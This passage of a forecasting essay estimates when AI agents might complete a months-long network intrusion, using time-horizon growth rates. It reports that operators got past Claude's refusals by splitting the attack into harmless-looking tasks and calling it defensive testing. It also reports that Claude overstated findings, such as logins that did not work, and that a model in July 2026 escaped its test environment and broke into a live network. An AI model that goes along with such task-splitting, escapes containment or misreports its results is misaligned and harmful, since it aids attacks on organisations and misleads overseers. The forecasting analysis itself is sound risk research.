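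The intrusion Anthropic investigated is the clearest real example of an attack that counts as a chain of short tasks. The operators split it up, put checkpoints between the tasks and had Claude do most of them. Claude also kept detailed records, so the work could resume after interruptions without anyone having to reconstruct it. Anthropic saw signs that the operators passed continuing access to other teams once the first stage had met its aims.

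The group also divided the work because Claude would probably have refused the operation as a whole. They gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own and said the work was defensive testing for a security company. This shows that an intrusion can be split into tasks that don't reveal their purpose to whoever carries them out, but not that Claude was incapable of longer tasks.

Claude also made errors that the checkpoints could catch. It often overstated its findings, sometimes claiming to have login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since people had to check the results.

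Anthropic doesn't say whether its figure of 80 to 90% counts actions, hours or something else, and an AI that makes several requests a second will produce most of the actions in almost any shared operation. The remaining 10 to 20% included the decisions about what to attack and when to continue. If those decisions require someone who understands the whole campaign, they could be the longest indivisible part even though they take little time. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

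### Attacks since then

People seem to have done less in some later incidents. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, finding previously unknown weaknesses on its own. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, also cites August reports that suspected Chinese operators had used autonomous systems against several government bodies in one Asian country. Irregular mentions a group of agents that sustained an intrusion from start to finish over several days.

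A few days on a live network is better evidence than a day on a cyber range, because real defenders can respond. It makes the human decision points in the 2025 campaign look less essential than they did at the time. But a few days is still a small part of six months, and the July model did not need to stay hidden for long to succeed.

Most attackers who use AI have instead used it to speed up and multiply attacks on known weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors affected. The attackers used cheap models and widely available software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC said AI made the attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and more numerous.

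Such attackers can always move on to another badly protected organisation, so they don't need an agent that can reliably complete any one intrusion. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. The rise in ordinary attacks is therefore weak evidence about a six-month intrusion into a particular well-defended network.

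## How each count changes the estimated date

A forecaster can turn either count into a date by asking when AI horizons will reach the required length. For the six-month intrusion, this takes three figures, all of which are assumptions:

- The whole intrusion takes 1,000 hours of human time.
- The longest task that an operator could assign and check separately takes 40 hours.
- The longest stretch that needs one continuous understanding takes 160 hours. This is the longest indivisible part.

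The last two figures can both be true of the same work. In the final stage, an operator might do four 40-hour jobs, each with a checkable result, while also following how the defenders react to all four. Someone new to the work could take over one of the jobs, but not the task of judging the defenders' reactions.

### Turning hours into months

The calculation starts from the 27-hour horizon of the best public models in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, the wait until horizons reach a required length is:

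months = 3.6 × log2(required hours / 27)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. For example, 1,000 hours is 37 times 27 hours, which takes 5.2 doublings, or about 19 months.

| What the forecaster compares with the horizon | Required hours | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole intrusion | 1,000 | 5.2 | 19 | June 2028 |
| The longest indivisible part | 160 | 2.6 | 9 | August 2027 |
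| The longest separate task | 40 | 0.6 | 2 | January 2027 |

The longest and shortest requirements differ by a factor of 25, but the dates are only 17 months apart. When horizons doubled every seven months, the same difference would have put the dates nearly three years apart. The choice of count therefore affects the date less when progress is fast.

The 40-hour date also marks only a small change in what models can do. Faisal says current models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. On METR's curve with β = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 40% of such tasks, so the success rate would rise only from 40% to 50% by January. One new model could easily make up the difference. By Cotra's account, Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon more than twice as long. AI companies may also have passed 40 hours already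 with unreleased models. If those models are 60 days ahead of the public ones, as METR assumed in its 2025 assessment of OpenAI, their horizon is about 40 hours.

### What checks do to the dates

If the intrusion consists of 25 tasks of 40 hours, each as hard for the AI as a typical task of that length, and failures are independent, an AI with a 40-hour horizon would complete all 25 in a row about once in 34 million attempts. January 2027 is therefore far too early for an operator who can't catch failures and try again.

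The checkpoint formula from earlier shows how much checks help. The second column below is the same for any success curve, because the success rate at 40 hours is always 50%. The last two columns depend on the curve's shape, and the constant-hazard column uses Ord's half-life model while the other uses METR's curve with an 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

| Share of failures caught | Chance of completing all 25 tasks in January 2027 | Even chance, constant hazard rate | Even chance, METR's curve |
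|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 34 million | June 2028 | November 2028 |
| 90% | 9% | July 2027 | September 2027 |
| 99% | 78% | Already reached | Already reached |

With checks that catch 90% of failures, the 1,000-hour date is nine to 11 months too late. An operator with such checks who waited until June 2028 would have a 93% chance of success at a constant hazard rate, compared with the 50% chance that the date is supposed to mark.

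The 78% in the last row is correct only if the AI can try again after every caught failure. It would need about 50 attempts on average to complete the 25 tasks. If one caught failure in ten alerted the defenders and ended the operation, the chance in January would fall from 78% to 8%.

Suppose the AI gets only one attempt at the indivisible 160-hour stretch, because the defenders are already reacting. The other 840 hours consist of 21 tasks of 40 hours, with checks that catch 90% of failures. At a constant hazard rate, the AI then needs a horizon of about 250 hours for an even chance of completing everything, which the trend reaches in November 2027. A 160-hour horizon would give it an even chance on the indivisible part alone, and it could still fail elsewhere. If the checks catch 99% of failures, the required horizon falls to 170 hours, which the trend reaches in September 2027.

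### How sensitive the dates are

The next table gives the estimated dates in months from November 2026, with one assumption changed at a time. Each success rate applies to the single piece of work at the top of its column, not to the whole chain.

| Assumption | 40 hours | 160 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 27-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, 50% success | 2 | 9 | 19 |
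| Doubling every 1.8 months | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Doubling every 5.7 months | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 4 | 18 | 36 |
| True horizon of 54 hours | Already reached | 6 | 15 |
| True horizon of 13.5 hours | 6 | 13 | 22 |
| 80% success | 9 | 16 | 26 |
| 10% success | Already reached | Already reached | 7 |

The doubling time matters most for the longest requirement. Increasing it from 3.6 to 7 months delays the 40-hour date by two months and the 1,000-hour date by almost a year and a half.

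Tests of cyberattack skills give some support for a slower rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on offensive cybersecurity tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. But estimates in this field have tended to become outdated quickly. AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models significantly exceeded even the faster trend.

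The current pace may not last. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If the doubling time returned to seven months in August 2027, the 1,000-hour date would slip from June 2028 to March 2029, but the two earlier dates would stay the same.

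Growth could also be faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) builds on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR thought progress there could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical pace, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. All the update's forecasters now expect that, at some point in 2027, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If they are right, the doubling time will probably shrink well before June 2028. The 1.8-month row is only an illustration of what would happen if the current pace doubled.

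If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, as Kokotajlo once suggested, the 1,000-hour date comes less than four months earlier, in February 2028.

### Errors in the hours

If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of two, every date moves by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

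Many of the other errors that METR examined make the best models' 50% horizons look too long. Some tasks appear very long only because someone overestimated their length, and these most affect the strongest models' horizons. METR's rough correction lowers the horizons by about 30%, which would delay each date by about two months, but the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

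ErnestScribbler's adjustment for people who tried a task and failed would instead move the dates one to two months earlier. The two corrections may roughly cancel out, though both come from METR's earlier set of tasks.

The forecaster's estimate of how long the work takes may be a larger source of error. When METR compared its staff's estimates with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four. Those tasks lasted hours and the staff knew exactly what they involved, but an outsider guessing the length of a 1,000-hour intrusion knows much less. Even an error of up to fourfold in either direction would put the single-task date anywhere from November 2027 to January 2029.

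The right horizon for intrusions may also be longer or shorter than METR's figure. Lyptus Research gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about three hours for offensive cybersecurity, a quarter of METR's estimate for the same model. If that gap still holds, today's horizon for such work is about seven hours, and every date comes seven months later. But Lyptus limited its agents to two million tokens, a fiftieth of what AISI allowed on its test networks. If Zero Energy would take a person 20 hours, the lower bound calculated earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra is 70 hours, and starting from that figure makes every date five months earlier.

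### The required success rate

On METR's curve with β = 1, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% means the horizon must be four times as long, which delays each date by seven months. Requiring 98% instead of 50% delays each date by 20 months. Both figures use the doubling time of the 50% horizon, which should apply because METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace.

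These delays depend on the slope of the fitted curve, which can be misleading. A few failures on very easy tasks made Claude Opus 4.6's curve too shallow. When METR recalculated the model's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay the estimated date by about 12 months on the original curve, but by seven or eight on the recalculated one.

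A lower success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many networks and needs to get into only one. At a 10% success rate, the AI could complete the whole intrusion as a single task about seven months from now, earlier than the date for a 160-hour task at 50%. This is the only case in which the single-task count gives an early date without checkpoints.

### A procedure for making an estimate

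The following steps produce an estimate that another forecaster can check and adjust.

1. Remove the waiting time. Count only the hours that a skilled person new to the target would spend working. Mistakes here do limited damage. If 400 of the 1,000 hours turned out to be waiting, the single-task date would move from June to March 2028.

2. Mark the points where somebody else could take over. At each one, apply the handover test from earlier, which asks whether a skilled stranger with good notes could continue without serious loss. Add the stranger's reading time to the next task. Eight hours of reading would turn a 40-hour task into a 48-hour one and delay its date by a month.

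3. Find the longest indivisible part. Settle its length before looking up any model's horizon, so that the answer can't influence the choice. In the example it is 160 hours.

4. Include the planning. At the 130 hours assumed earlier for the leader, the 160-hour stretch is still the longest part. If the leader spends two hours on it each working day instead of one, planning takes 260 hours. If only one planner can do it, planning becomes the longest indivisible part, and its date is November 2027.

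5. Decide which failures the operator can retry. For each task, estimate what share of failures a check would catch and how often a caught failure would end the operation. With one attempt at the 160-hour stretch and checks that catch 90% of failures elsewhere, the example requires a horizon of about 250 hours.

6. Report a range and state the count. For the example, a forecaster could write: "Counting a 160-hour indivisible part and 21 separate tasks that the operator can retry, the best public models will have an even chance of completing the intrusion in about November 2027, with a range from June 2027 to spring 2029." The range allows for a current horizon between seven and 70 hours and a doubling time between 3.6 and 5.7 months. It leaves out errors in the 1,000, 160 and 40 hours, so a forecaster who is unsure of those figures should repeat the calculation with others.
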